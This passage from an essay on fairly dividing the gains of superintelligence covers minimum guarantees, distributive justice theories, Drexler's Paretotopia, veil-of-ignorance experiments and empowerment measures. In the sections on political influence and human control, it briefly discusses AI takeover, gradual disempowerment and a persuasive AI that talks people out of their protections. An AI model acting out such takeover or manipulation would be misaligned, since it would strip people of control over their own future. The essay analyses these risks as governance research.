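| Yearly income | $4,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Free elections | no | yes | yes | no |

Compared with today, Mariam loses nothing. She will live eight years longer, she earns 50% more, and she never had a real vote. Compared with a world without superintelligence, she gains three years of life but loses $2,000 a year and the elections her country would have held. She falls short of the decent level on everything. A Swiss surgeon whose income drops from $300,000 to $50,000 loses a lot compared with today but still meets the decent level.

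The present baseline is the easiest to check, and it may be cheap. If the economy grows tenfold, keeping everyone at their old income costs at most a tenth of output. But it also protects the surgeon's advantage over Mariam and the position of Mariam's rulers. Nor can it be applied literally to health, because a promise that nobody's health will get worse would mean that a fit 60-year-old never ages. It has to mean something like giving her, at 80, the health that 80-year-olds have today.

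The counterfactual baseline, meaning how someone would have fared without superintelligence, is the natural test of whether it has harmed them, but nobody can observe it. Mariam's income after 20 years would have been about $4,900 if it had grown by 1 percent a year and about $8,000 at 3.5 percent, and whoever owes her compensation will argue for the lower figure. This baseline can also excuse heartless conduct. If Mariam has a cancer that would have killed her at 40 without superintelligence, a company that refuses her an AI-designed cure leaves her no worse off than the baseline.

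A fixed standard avoids these problems. The essay *A future where everyone is okay* describes a good future in roughly these terms, as one where every person has enough. But somebody still has to choose the level, and people above it could lose an enormous amount without falling below it. A sensible guarantee would probably rely mainly on a fixed standard and use the present baseline during the transition, when sudden losses do the most damage and are easiest to measure.

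### Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's principles

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the weight people give to sharing, whatever weight they give it now. They take this approach to avoid having to settle first how much equality matters, and it leads them to three principles of allocation: universal benefit, "epsilon-magnanimity" and continuity.

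Universal benefit means that everyone alive at the transition gets some share of the benefits. Everyone bears the risk, even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Nobody could compensate her after a catastrophe, so fairness requires that she share in the benefits if things go well.

A baseline that leaves people only as well off as they would have been without superintelligence doesn't compensate them for the risk of building it. Say Mariam's life without superintelligence is worth 100 to her, and building it carries a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. To break even, she needs a good outcome to be worth just over 105, or 125 if the risk is 20 percent. Bostrom and colleagues do not calculate how much compensation the risk would require, and they warn that charging people for every risk they impose could prevent useful experiments, which also benefit people who never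 paid for them.

Epsilon-magnanimity means being at least slightly generous, after the mathematician's symbol for a tiny positive quantity. If 5 percent of world output could give every person $40,000 a year plus futuristic health care, the case for doing so would be much stronger than the case for a basic income today, which would cost a larger share of output and buy less. World output would have to grow 50 to 75 times, or about six doublings, to make this possible. At the past century's pace of one doubling of output per person every 35 years, that would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month.

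Bostrom noted in 2003 that even a tiny share of such a vast total would be worth a lot, so he and his colleagues think the priority is to make sure there is at least some generosity. They argue that many people alive now would rank a future with some generosity higher, that rulers who are unsure which moral views are correct can satisfy several of them while giving up very little, and that most people would at least like to avoid being "a complete jerk". The world could achieve this by leaving many different people with some influence, or by making sure that whoever ends up with all the power is slightly generous.

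Continuity means limiting upheaval, which Bostrom and colleagues divide into concentration, where wealth and power become more unequal, and permutation, where people swap places and their current wealth no longer predicts their future wealth. Superintelligence makes extreme versions of both more likely. The first developer might gain a decisive advantage, and a government with automated police would no longer need public support. While the winners are still unknown, most people would benefit from insuring themselves against losing power as well as money, because most would rather be sure of running their own life than take a 10 percent chance of running ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of running none.

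Continuity appeals most to people who have something to lose. Mariam might do better if everyone's position were reassigned at random. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that this would benefit the poor on average, but reply that people who care about the poor usually want a smaller gap between rich and poor, rather than a few poor people trading places with the rich.

Epsilon-magnanimity is the most promising of the three for health and living conditions, because a vast economy could provide them with a tiny fraction of its resources. It does much less for political representation, because Bostrom and colleagues limit the principle to values that people oppose only because of the cost. A ruler can give Mariam a hospital and remain just as powerful, but if he gives her a vote that might remove him from office, he risks losing power that economic growth can't replace.

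### Is it enough if everyone has enough?

The minimum guarantee closely resembles sufficientarianism, the philosophical view that what matters about a distribution is whether everyone has enough. Harry Frankfurt made the classic case for it in his 1987 article "Equality as a Moral Ideal". Suppose ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If they share equally, each gets four and all ten die. An unequal division can save eight. Frankfurt thought that when inequality disturbs us, it is usually because some people have too little.

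By "enough" Frankfurt meant more than survival. In his later book *On Inequality*, the standard is a life that a person could reasonably find satisfying. He added that he did not oppose policies to reduce inequality, only the idea that equality is valuable for its own sake. According to *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), what counts as enough may differ from person to person, depending on their aims and circumstances. That makes it hard to fix a level in advance. If medicine could keep people healthy for 300 years, whether anyone could reasonably be satisfied with 80 would probably depend on what everyone else was getting, so deciding what is enough would again involve comparing people.

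Paula Casal, a philosopher at Pompeu Fabra University, separated two claims that sufficientarians tend to treat as one. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to have enough. The negative thesis is that, once they do, further principles such as equality are irrelevant. In the earlier economy of 100 people and 1,000 units, if 2 units are enough for anyone, giving everyone enough takes 200. On the negative thesis, it doesn't matter whether the other 800 go to everyone or to one person.

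Casal accepts the positive thesis, but *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes her as saying that the argument "fails to establish" that the division of the extra resources doesn't matter. Showing that hunger is worse than inequality doesn't show that inequality is harmless. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), she concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority (the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is) but cannot replace them. Sufficientarians can concede much of this. Timmer (2021) discusses three theses that they combine in different ways, and one holds only that our reasons for helping people change once they have enough.

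Casal and others also object that some versions favor people just below the line over people far below it. If the line is 10 and you can raise either one person from 9 to 10 or another from 2 to 7, getting as many people as possible to the line means helping the person at 9, who needs it less and gains less. The problem disappears once the guarantee works, because nobody is below the line. During a transition, however, a government that publishes the number of people below the line has a reason to help those closest to it first.

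Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of health raises a different problem, which Karl Widerquist describes in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2024). If helping someone below the minimum always takes precedence over small benefits above it, and rare diseases and accidents keep pushing people below, then a society must spend everything it can spare on harder and harder cases. That leaves nothing to raise anyone above the minimum, so the minimum becomes a maximum. Superintelligence might help, since a cure is cheap to copy once it has been found. It might also make the problem worse, because there could always be one more expensive treatment to try on a dying patient.

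Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, avoids the problem by asking for "adequate protection", on the grounds that no society can bring every patient up to the threshold. A health guarantee would then promise care of a certain quality rather than a certain state of health, which is a weaker promise but one a government could keep.

### The Earthly Utopia bargain

An online essay, which its author no longer endorses, describes a bargain called Earthly Utopia. Humanity would get ten billion years on Earth, with freedom, beauty, discovery and deep relationships, and almost every person's life would be better than the best life anyone has lived so far. In return, humanity could never use anything outside the solar system. The essay predicted that almost any group of people would take the deal, and that wiser versions of the same people might regard it as the greatest catastrophe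 ever.

The second reaction comes from how many possible lives Earthly Utopia gives up. With ten billion people at a time, each living 100 years, it would contain 10<sup>18</sup> lives over the ten billion years. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support roughly 10<sup>35</sup> biological human lives, so only about one in a hundred quadrillion of those would be lived.

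A sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis should take the bargain, because everyone who ever lives has far more than enough and people who never exist don't fall below any threshold. Someone who thinks we have strong reasons to create happy people must reject it. People who disagree about the bargain therefore mostly disagree about possible people, and a minimum guarantee can't settle that, because it protects only people who actually exist.

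Casal's preferred version of sufficiency gives another reason to hesitate before expanding. She argues that our best excuse for damaging nature is our own need, and that we lose this excuse once everyone has enough. She is concerned about pollution, climate change and the suffering and extinction of other species. Mining a lifeless asteroid may not harm anything in the same way.

The bargain also falls short as a guarantee in two ways. It would give superb lives to *almost* every person, but a strict minimum would have to cover everyone. And it includes "expansive freedom" but leaves open who governs and who would have the power to keep humanity inside the solar system for ten billion years.

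### Why a vote is different from a vaccine

A doctor can protect Mariam from measles whether or not her neighbours are healthy, and she loses nothing if they become healthier. But the worth of her vote depends on how much influence other people have.

Suppose 101 people decide everything by majority, and each votes independently by tossing a coin. Any one person's vote then decides the outcome about 8 percent of the time. Now suppose one of them uses an extremely persuasive AI to deliver 20 votes as a block. The law hasn't changed, and everyone still has one vote, but for each of the 81 people outside the block, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls to about 0.7 percent. With a block of 40, it falls to roughly one in 15 million. Real voters don't toss coins, so the exact figures mean little, but a block does reduce everyone else's chance of deciding the outcome.

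Formal representation is the legal right to vote, stand for office and have each vote counted equally. Effective influence is how much political outcomes would change if a person, or people like them, wanted something else. A government can keep formal representation intact while people lose effective influence, and lobbying already weakens the link between the two to some extent. OpenAI's principles of April 2026 call for democratic decisions about AI, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* asks how that is supposed to work while AI companies spend millions on politics.

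Superintelligence could widen the gap between rulers and ruled. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, points out that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. He thinks that after superintelligence, people will have civil liberties only if those who control it allow them. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Voters can punish a minister for a bad decision because they can more or less tell it was bad, but they may be unable to judge a superintelligence's decisions if they cannot follow them.

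Consent has a similar weakness. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that can talk almost anyone into almost any deal. People might then vote to give up the guarantee, even in a vote that was free by every legal test. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser of their own.

A million tenants who each have almost no influence can still get a rent law passed, and politicians who expect this will treat them better in advance. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) accepts that a slow transfer of control to AI would be very bad for humanity as a whole, but argues that most people might hardly notice, because nearly every individual already lives at the mercy of decisions made elsewhere. This is true of one person acting alone, but that person can still lose the protection that comes from being part of a large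 group.

What the guarantee should preserve depends on why political participation is valuable. One reason is that many voters know more than a few rulers, but a superintelligence might know everything the voters do. Another is that voting forces a government to consider everyone's interests, though Bostrom and colleagues think a superintelligence might infer people's preferences without asking. A third is that taking part is good in itself. That might remain true, or people might come to see participation as quaint once their interventions only make things worse. But even a system that infers everyone's preferences correctly could later stop acting on them, and an enforceable vote would let people respond. Whether such a vote can last when rulers no longer need anyone's labour is a separate question.

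### When only rank counts

Economists call a good positional when its value to you depends on how much you have compared with others. If everyone's income rises tenfold, the richest family in town still gets the house with the best view. Legal representation is also positional, since a tenant with an excellent AI lawyer may lose to a landlord with a slightly better one. Health is mostly not positional, though a place on the waiting list for a donated kidney is. Living conditions are partly positional, because other people may outbid you for a flat even though their having good food doesn't make yours worse.

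Casal cites research suggesting that satisfaction in North America peaked in the 1950s, although people there have become far richer since. One explanation is that people care about their rank, which growth cannot raise for everyone. People may also get used to what they have.

A government can limit the gap between the highest and lowest ranks, but it cannot guarantee everyone a high rank. Promising that nobody's rank will fall would make the present order permanent, since nobody can rise unless someone else falls. If 100 people agreed that no one may have more than ten times as much political influence as anyone else, one person could hold at most about 9 percent of the total, with the other 99 sharing the rest equally. Influence is hard to measure, so a real rule would have to apply to things like votes, campaign money and control of AI systems.

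Guaranteeing some people a minimum of political influence means limiting the influence of others. A sufficientarian who wants everyone to have enough say must therefore also care about inequality, at least in the kinds of wealth that buy influence.

### A comfortable future without control

The economist Jakub Growiec has tried to work out what a good future would look like with a superintelligence in charge. He thinks people try to control their surroundings, which means they try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find better methods. From this he infers what humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" would include, using the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. We would want humanity to have as much of the universe's matter and energy as possible, which rules out Earthly Utopia. We would also want control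 over illness, ageing and death, and a better understanding of the world.

He thinks the outcome will be good only if the superintelligence pursues this volition for us, keeps improving its understanding of it, and never starts to seek control at our expense. He doesn't know how anyone could bring this about. He also suspects, though he says he can't prove it, that humanity's volition includes a refusal to give up control. In that case, even a peaceful takeover that left everyone healthy and rich could be dystopian, and the people his good future is meant to benefit might reject it.

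Growiec's starting point is open to doubt, since people willingly hand control to surgeons and pilots every day. But they can refuse an operation or take the train next time, whereas a superintelligence in charge of everything might never give control back. Growiec also leaves open whether humanity's volition covers everyone or only the groups that contribute to the economy. Under full automation, the narrower definition would exclude almost everyone the guarantee is for.

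OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) says the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. The company also wants to preserve individual agency and freedom, but it sets no minimum for anyone's health or living conditions. Human control alone would not secure political representation either, because a single government could exercise it in humanity's name while Mariam still had no vote.

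## How unequal shares may be above the minimum

A guaranteed minimum might use up only a small part of the gains. Suppose 100 people each hold 1 unit of resources, and AI raises the total from 100 to 100,000. If the richest person takes 99 percent, the other 99 people hold about 10 units each. If they all share equally, each holds 1,000. Everyone becomes at least about ten times richer either way, so a minimum of 5 units would allow both divisions.

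How much better equal shares are depends on how much good extra resources do. People usually buy what they need most first, so an extra unit does less for someone who already has a lot. A common way to model this is to measure a person's benefit by the base-10 logarithm of what they hold. Going from 1 unit to 10 then does as much good as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The average benefit when one person takes 99 percent is

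$$\frac{99\log_{10}(10.1)+\log_{10}(99{,}000)}{100}\approx 1.04$$

and under equal shares it is 3. Since 1.04 is the logarithm of about 11, the concentrated division does no more good than an economy that grows only elevenfold and shares the result equally.

If benefit rises in proportion to wealth, the average is 1,000 under both divisions. Someone might value resources this way if they want to create as many happy digital minds as possible, or if they could keep buying extra years of life.

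### Equality, priority and the difference principle

Strict egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, so they prefer equal shares in the example, whether or not people benefit less from extra resources as they get more.

In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the British philosopher Derek Parfit separated this from the idea that we should give priority to people who are worse off. He discusses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a choice between giving one child a greater benefit and helping another child who is worse off. On the priority view, a person's priority depends on how badly off they are, regardless of how they compare with anyone else.

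The priority view is distinct from the point about logarithms, though the two are easy to confuse. In *On giving priority to the worse off*, an unpublished 1991 manuscript, Parfit explains that the view gives more moral weight to benefits for people who are worse off, in addition to the fact that resources do less good for the rich. On the logarithmic measure, raising one person from 10 units to 1,000 and raising another from 1,000 to 100,000 are equal benefits. A utilitarian, who adds up benefits regardless of who gets them, has no preference between the two, while a prioritarian would help the person with 10. For the same reason, if benefit rises in proportion to wealth, a prioritarian still prefers equal shares and a utilitarian is indifferent.

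John Rawls's difference principle concerns only the people at the bottom. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes it as requiring that inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". Rawls also required equal basic liberties and a fair chance for everyone to reach the better positions.

With a fixed total of 100,000 for 100 people, the difference principle requires equal shares, since any other division leaves somebody with less than 1,000. It can favor unequal shares when the division affects the total. Suppose equal sharing discouraged people from building things, so the total was only 50,000, or 500 each. If one person could keep 40,600, the total would reach 100,000 and the other 99 would have 600 each. The difference principle favors the unequal division because the worst off have 600 instead of 500. A prioritarian would agree, but would also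 let one of the 99 drop from 600 to 599 if this made the other 98 much richer, which Rawls's principle, read strictly, forbids.

### Limits on wealth and equal standing

Other philosophers focus on the top of the distribution. In *Having Too Much*, Ingrid Robeyns introduced limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more than they need for a fully flourishing life. She argues that great fortunes undermine political equality and that the money could meet urgent needs. Both arguments are about the consequences of wealth in the world as it is, and in *Why Limitarianism?* she restricts the view to that world and ones close to it.

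A world a thousand times richer may not be close enough. If 50 units paid for a fully flourishing life, a limit of 50 would rule out the fortune of 99,000, but it would also rule out everyone having 1,000. *Limitarianism and relative thresholds* proposes a limit that depends on what other people have. If nobody could hold more than ten times the average, the richest person would keep 10,000 and the others would have 909 each. Average benefit on the logarithmic measure would be 2.97, against 3 for equal shares, so breaking up the largest fortune achieves nearly all of the improvement that full equality would. If each extra unit brings the same benefit however much someone has, the limit wouldn't change the average benefit, and the case for it would have to rest mostly on politics.

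In her 1999 article "What Is the Point of Equality?" the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that egalitarians should aim for a society in which people relate to each other as equals and nobody dominates or looks down on anyone else, rather than focus on comparing how much people have. Once everyone has what they need to take part in society as an equal, she is less troubled by differences in income, provided that the rich can't turn their money into status and power.

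On this view, a person who spends 99,000 units on a private collection of telescopes does little wrong, but if they buy control of the courts and the police robots, the other 99 people become subordinates, and would still be subordinates if they had 1,000 units each. This concern doesn't depend on how quickly the benefit of extra resources diminishes. But institutions would have to be remarkable to stop a person who owns 99 percent of everything from gaining power over everyone else.

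Apart from fairness, another reason to spread wealth is that it can help fund things many people want for moral reasons but few will pay for alone, such as an end to factory farming. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses these goods. Suppose each person gets 1 point from a unit spent on themselves and 0.02 points from every unit anyone spends on ending factory farming. Nobody gives alone, but if all 100 people agree to give a unit each, everyone loses 1 point and gains 2. With equal shares, this deal can cover almost everything they own. If one person holds 99,000 units and the others hold 1,000 between them, the richest person would give at most about 20 units in return for the others giving everything they have. Spreading wealth helps in this way only if people can make such deals and keep them.

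### Levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, destroying all but 10 of the richest person's 99,000 units would make things better in at least one way, even though nobody would gain. Many philosophers find this absurd and reject strict equality because of it.

The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the conclusion but doesn't think we should blind everyone to make things fair to the blind. Mises Wire quotes him as saying, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." The article is hostile, and mocks him by imagining that he would console a witness to a plane crash by pointing out that nobody survived.

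In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that the priority view can't explain why a gap of 1,000 between two people seems more troubling than a gap of 10, or why some well-off people feel guilty about doing better than others. A rich prioritarian can regret that the poor are badly off and that society does so little for them, but has no reason to regret the gap itself.

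The priority view still seems the safer guide to dividing things, because it never gives a reason to destroy something that could help somebody. But in the example, the other 99 people might gain from the loss of the fortune even if they received none of it, because someone who owns 99 percent of everything can outbid them for land and outspend them in elections. So the example isn't a pure case of levelling down, and limitarians and followers of Anderson can have a reason to shrink the fortune without believing that equality is good in itself.

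### Incentives once AI does the inventing

The difference principle allows inequality largely because higher pay can persuade people to train, work hard and invest, which may leave even the poorest with more. If AI does the inventing and machines do the work, paying people more would no longer produce more inventions. The principle would then require nearly equal shares. People may still want a return on their savings, as Albrecht argues, but a public fund could do the saving instead.

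Incentives still matter before AI takes over inventing, because investors have to be persuaded to pay for it. A rule that made all fortunes equal on the day it took over would discourage them from investing years earlier. Some inequality may therefore have to continue after it has stopped being useful, because people invested on the promise that they could keep their gains.

How much inequality to allow depends partly on how a limit would affect founders and investors. A limit of ten times the average would reduce a fortune of 99,000 to 10,000. For a founder whose benefit is logarithmic, that lowers the fortune's worth from 5 to 4, which preserves four-fifths of the reward. Large investors who spread their money over many projects care more about the expected payout in money, so for them the limit removes nine-tenths of the reward. They may still invest if the remaining tenth compensates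 them for the risk.

The logarithmic measure also shows how much output is worth giving up for equal shares. Equal shares are better than the division in which one person takes 99 percent, even if sharing equally shrinks the total by 98 percent. They are better than the division with the limit only if the total shrinks by less than 7 percent. Incentives can therefore easily justify moderate inequality, but they would justify one person owning almost everything only if equal sharing nearly destroyed the economy. A utilitarian who thinks each extra unit of resources brings the same benefit would reject equal shares if they reduced output at all.

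### Drexler's Paretotopia

All these rules assume that somebody can apply them, but rival countries or companies may fight over the gains instead. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks enormous growth gives them a reason not to. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he considered what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. A Paretotopia is a future in which almost everyone is better off, and which a wide range of people would strongly prefer to the present.

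Suppose two countries each hold half the world's resources. They can share the total after growth equally, or one of them can try to seize 90 percent of it. If the attempt fails, that country keeps what it had at the start but gets none of the growth. The table shows how likely the attempt must be to succeed before it is better for that country than sharing.

| Growth in the total | Gain from half (logarithm) | Gain from 90% (logarithm) | Chance of success needed | Chance needed if benefit doesn't diminish |
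|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.18 | 0.43 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 1.26 | 80% | 53% |
| 1,000 times | 3.00 | 3.26 | 92% | 56% |

After thousandfold growth, seizing 90 percent would benefit a country only slightly more than sharing, so it should try only if it is at least 92 percent sure of winning. If a war could also destroy what it already has, it should be even more certain.

In a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler admits a difficulty with the logarithm, which makes doubling $100 million worth as much as doubling $100,000. By the same logic, having 90 percent instead of half is worth the same extra 0.26 however large the total becomes. He replies that most people would be far keener to double their present income than to double a huge windfall, so the extra looks small to them now. The table's argument holds without this reply, because the extra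 stays the same while the amount at risk grows.

Drexler's argument also assumes that leaders care more about absolute gains than about rank, though Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Each additional unit of resources must benefit them less than the last, because a country that values every unit equally would gamble at odds only slightly better than even. Leaders must also believe in the growth before it arrives. A leader who expects the total to rise by only half would attack with a 41 percent chance of winning.

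The weakest assumption may be that nobody can win safely. According to the table, a country with a 99 percent chance of success should still attack, and superintelligence might give its first developer such odds. Drexler thinks that defence can be stable even when resources are unequal, so one country's wealth need not threaten another, but he leaves the full argument for elsewhere.

A Paretotopia does not have to be fair either. The division in which one person takes 99 percent qualifies because it makes everyone better off. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that when parties trade freely, each one's gains tend to be proportional to what it started with, and suggests that this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows by many orders of magnitude. A prioritarian would question leaving the poorest with 10 when they could have 1,000.

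### What people choose when they don't know their position

Rawls proposed finding fair rules by imagining that you choose them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position you will have in society. He thought people would then make the worst-off position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average benefit.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested these predictions on groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland. The students read about four rules:

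- raise the lowest income as far as possible
- raise the average as far as possible
- raise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum
- raise the average after limiting the gap between richest and poorest

In most versions, participants first practised alone. They drew random slips of paper that assigned them to an income class, and earned $1 for every $10,000 on the slip. Each group then discussed the rules, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted in secret. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters paid the members under the chosen rule, again assigning income classes at random. Otherwise the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

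Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, about 78 percent chose to raise the average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Ten chose to raise the average alone, and only one chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible. The results were nearly the same in communist Poland as in North America, though the Polish groups set a much higher minimum, about $19,700 a year on average compared with $10,000 to $11,000 in North America. Seven groups failed to agree, all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly cut off discussion after five minutes.

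Many of the students wanted a minimum so that nobody would starve, but worried that a generous one would weaken the incentive to work. One student liked the idea of raising the lowest income as far as possible, then asked "why should I work?" That worry would matter much less once superintelligent machines did the work.

The students' favourite rule also gives no reason to prefer either division in the thousandfold example if the minimum is 10 or less, because both divisions meet the minimum and have the same average. In a sample problem from the experiment, the highest income was less than three times the lowest, whereas in the thousandfold example it is almost 10,000 times the lowest. *Choosing Inequality* (Wolf and Lenger, 2013) did find that participants in an experimental democracy accepted stark inequality if there was a strong income floor. But the payoffs in all these experiments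 were small, and losing a few dollars is very different from being poor for life.

Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, tried to give being worst off more serious consequences. Participants chose how to split money between two players without knowing which one they would be. They could choose 240 for one player and nothing for the other, or more equal splits with smaller totals, down to 80 each. The players later earned additional money by moving sliders to an exact position, and in one version only players with at least 75 could see the numbers that made this easy. In that version, a clear majority chose 80 each, while two earlier experiments had found only 9 and 13.7 percent of participants following Rawls's principle. Since only the equal split gave both players at least 75, the result supports a guaranteed minimum at least as much as it supports Rawls's principle.

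The study closest to this subject is *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), by Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford. It reports five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, in which some positions had denser fields than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players who already had good fields. In half of the conditions, participants chose behind the veil, without knowing their own position, and in the other half they were told it first.

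In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were about nine times as high behind the veil, though with a wide margin of error. In the next three studies, they were two to five times as high. The effect disappeared in the fifth, where the researchers labelled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts, so the wording seems to matter.

The researchers then gave people a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst off, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice when it would now cost them money, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen behind the veil to maximise the harvest, only 29 percent kept their choice when it would now disadvantage them.

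These results don't contradict Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, because Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer the popular compromise of a minimum plus a high average. The participants all lived in Britain, the largest harvest bonus was £1.50, and the other "players" were secretly computer programs. Nobody owned the assistant, and people might choose differently if one of the players had paid to build it.

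Weidinger and colleagues found that choices behind the veil reflect concern for fairness more than fear of ending up last. In their first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained 51 percent of the variation in these choices, and their attitude to risk explained 6.5 percent. Heufer, Shachat and Xu (2025), in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*, gave people matching choices about risky investments and about dividing wealth, and found that people's taste for equality was unrelated to their taste for risk.

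Outside the laboratory, people distinguish sharply between income from effort and income from luck, according to *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021), a survey of the research. Many even reject the principle that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. If owning the right stocks comes to look more like luck than effort, support for redistribution could grow, although it also depends on people trusting the government that carries it out.

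The newest replication, *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), put AI agents in place of students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's procedure. Of 33 AI groups, 29 chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum, compared with 23 of 34 human groups in the original data it used. But the choice of model made a large difference. Groups of Chinese models chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible in 14 of 33 cases, while groups of American models did so in 4. When the agents were described in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups reached no agreement. The experiment is poor evidence about what people want, but a government that asked an AI system how to divide the gains might get an answer that depends on the model it used.

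## Defining and measuring human empowerment

Two people with equal shares can lead very unequal lives. In a 1979 lecture, the economist Amartya Sen compared two people with the same resources, one of whom uses a wheelchair. The wheelchair user can't get into some buildings and has to pay for the chair, which leaves less money for everything else. Sen concluded that we should judge how well off people are by what they can do and be.

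Empowerment means a person's real ability to pursue a wide range of possible goals, now and later. The same share of the gains from superintelligence can empower one person more than another. An engineer can do a lot with an hour of free computing, but someone without electricity can't use it. Free AI tutoring does little for a girl whose parents won't let her study. If the goal is empowerment, a government can't tell how well it is sharing the gains just by adding up what it has handed out.

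### The capability approach

Sen called these real opportunities "capabilities". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) distinguishes them from merely formal freedoms. A woman with the legal right to vote lacks the capability to vote if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Capabilities also differ from what people end up doing. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go hungry, but only the person who fasts could have eaten.

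Sen objected to using happiness as the measure because people living in deprivation often learn to expect little, so a small improvement pleases them a lot. A government that tried to make everyone equally happy would then give less to those who need more, because they are easier to satisfy.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned the approach into a partial theory of justice. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's political environment, and wants governments to secure at least a threshold level of each for everyone. Her proposal is close to the minimum guarantee, but stated in terms of abilities. Sen preferred to leave the choice of capabilities to public debate rather than fix a list.

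Without a list of capabilities, it is hard to say which abilities count. Capabilities include trivial abilities, such as choosing between two equally good brands of washing liquid, and harmful ones, such as killing. Some philosophers reserve the word "capability" for abilities worth having. Others reply that it should cover harmful abilities too, because you can't understand a wife's situation without knowing whether her husband is able to beat her.

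### Power to act and power over others

A farmer who buys a tractor can plough more land without commanding anyone. Philosophers call this "power to". A landlord who can evict the farmer whenever he likes has "power over" him. Even if the landlord never evicts anyone, the farmer still depends on his kindness, and so lacks non-domination, or freedom from another's unchecked power.

A tractor makes a tenant farmer more productive but doesn't reduce the landlord's power over the farmer. On a much larger scale, superintelligence could give everyone powerful tools while a few people decide who gets to keep them. Some scholars think the freedom in Sen's capability approach resembles non-domination, which means not being subject to another's arbitrary power, though they disagree about how closely. Mathematical measures of empowerment mostly capture the power to act.

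### Counting the places you can reach

The best-known measure comes from research on robots and artificial life. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, wanted a goal that would suit any creature in any environment. They noticed that animals seek status, people seek money and board-game players seek positions with many possible moves, all of which keep options open. They defined empowerment as how strongly an agent's actions can determine what it later observes:

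$$E=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here *A* is the agent's sequence of actions and *S* is what it observes afterwards. *I* is the mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much you can learn about the actions from the observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the result of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

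A person in a room of three by three cells can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. From the centre, one move can end in any of five cells, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of empowerment. From a corner, it can end in three, which gives 1.58 bits. With two moves, the person can reach all nine cells from the centre (3.17 bits) and six from a corner (2.58 bits).

If a guard dragged the person back to the corner after every move, their empowerment would be zero. It would also be zero if every move sent them to a random cell. They might then see the whole room, but nothing they did would affect where they ended up.

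The agent also has to notice the results. On an endless grid, an agent can reach 61 cells in five moves, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues found that a pushable box nearby can raise this to as much as 7.79 bits, because the same final cell counts as a different result if the box is in a different place. If the agent can't perceive the box, the box adds nothing.

The measure doesn't depend on whether the results are useful to the agent. One critic imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a machine that scrambles everything they type and uses the scrambled text to determine the fate of the universe. Every keystroke would produce a different universe, so the person's empowerment would be enormous, but they couldn't bring about anything they wanted.

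### One person's power in Heitzig and Potham's objective

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, start from goals instead. They want to give AI systems the objective of increasing human power and spreading it fairly. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they chose formulas with properties they wanted. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derived most of the formulas from explicit requirements. The formulas below come from the later version.

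The AI in this theory has a long list of goals a person might have, but it never tries to find out what anyone wants. Each goal is a condition of the world, such as the person being in Paris. The AI also has a model of how people with a given goal behave, including the mistakes they make.

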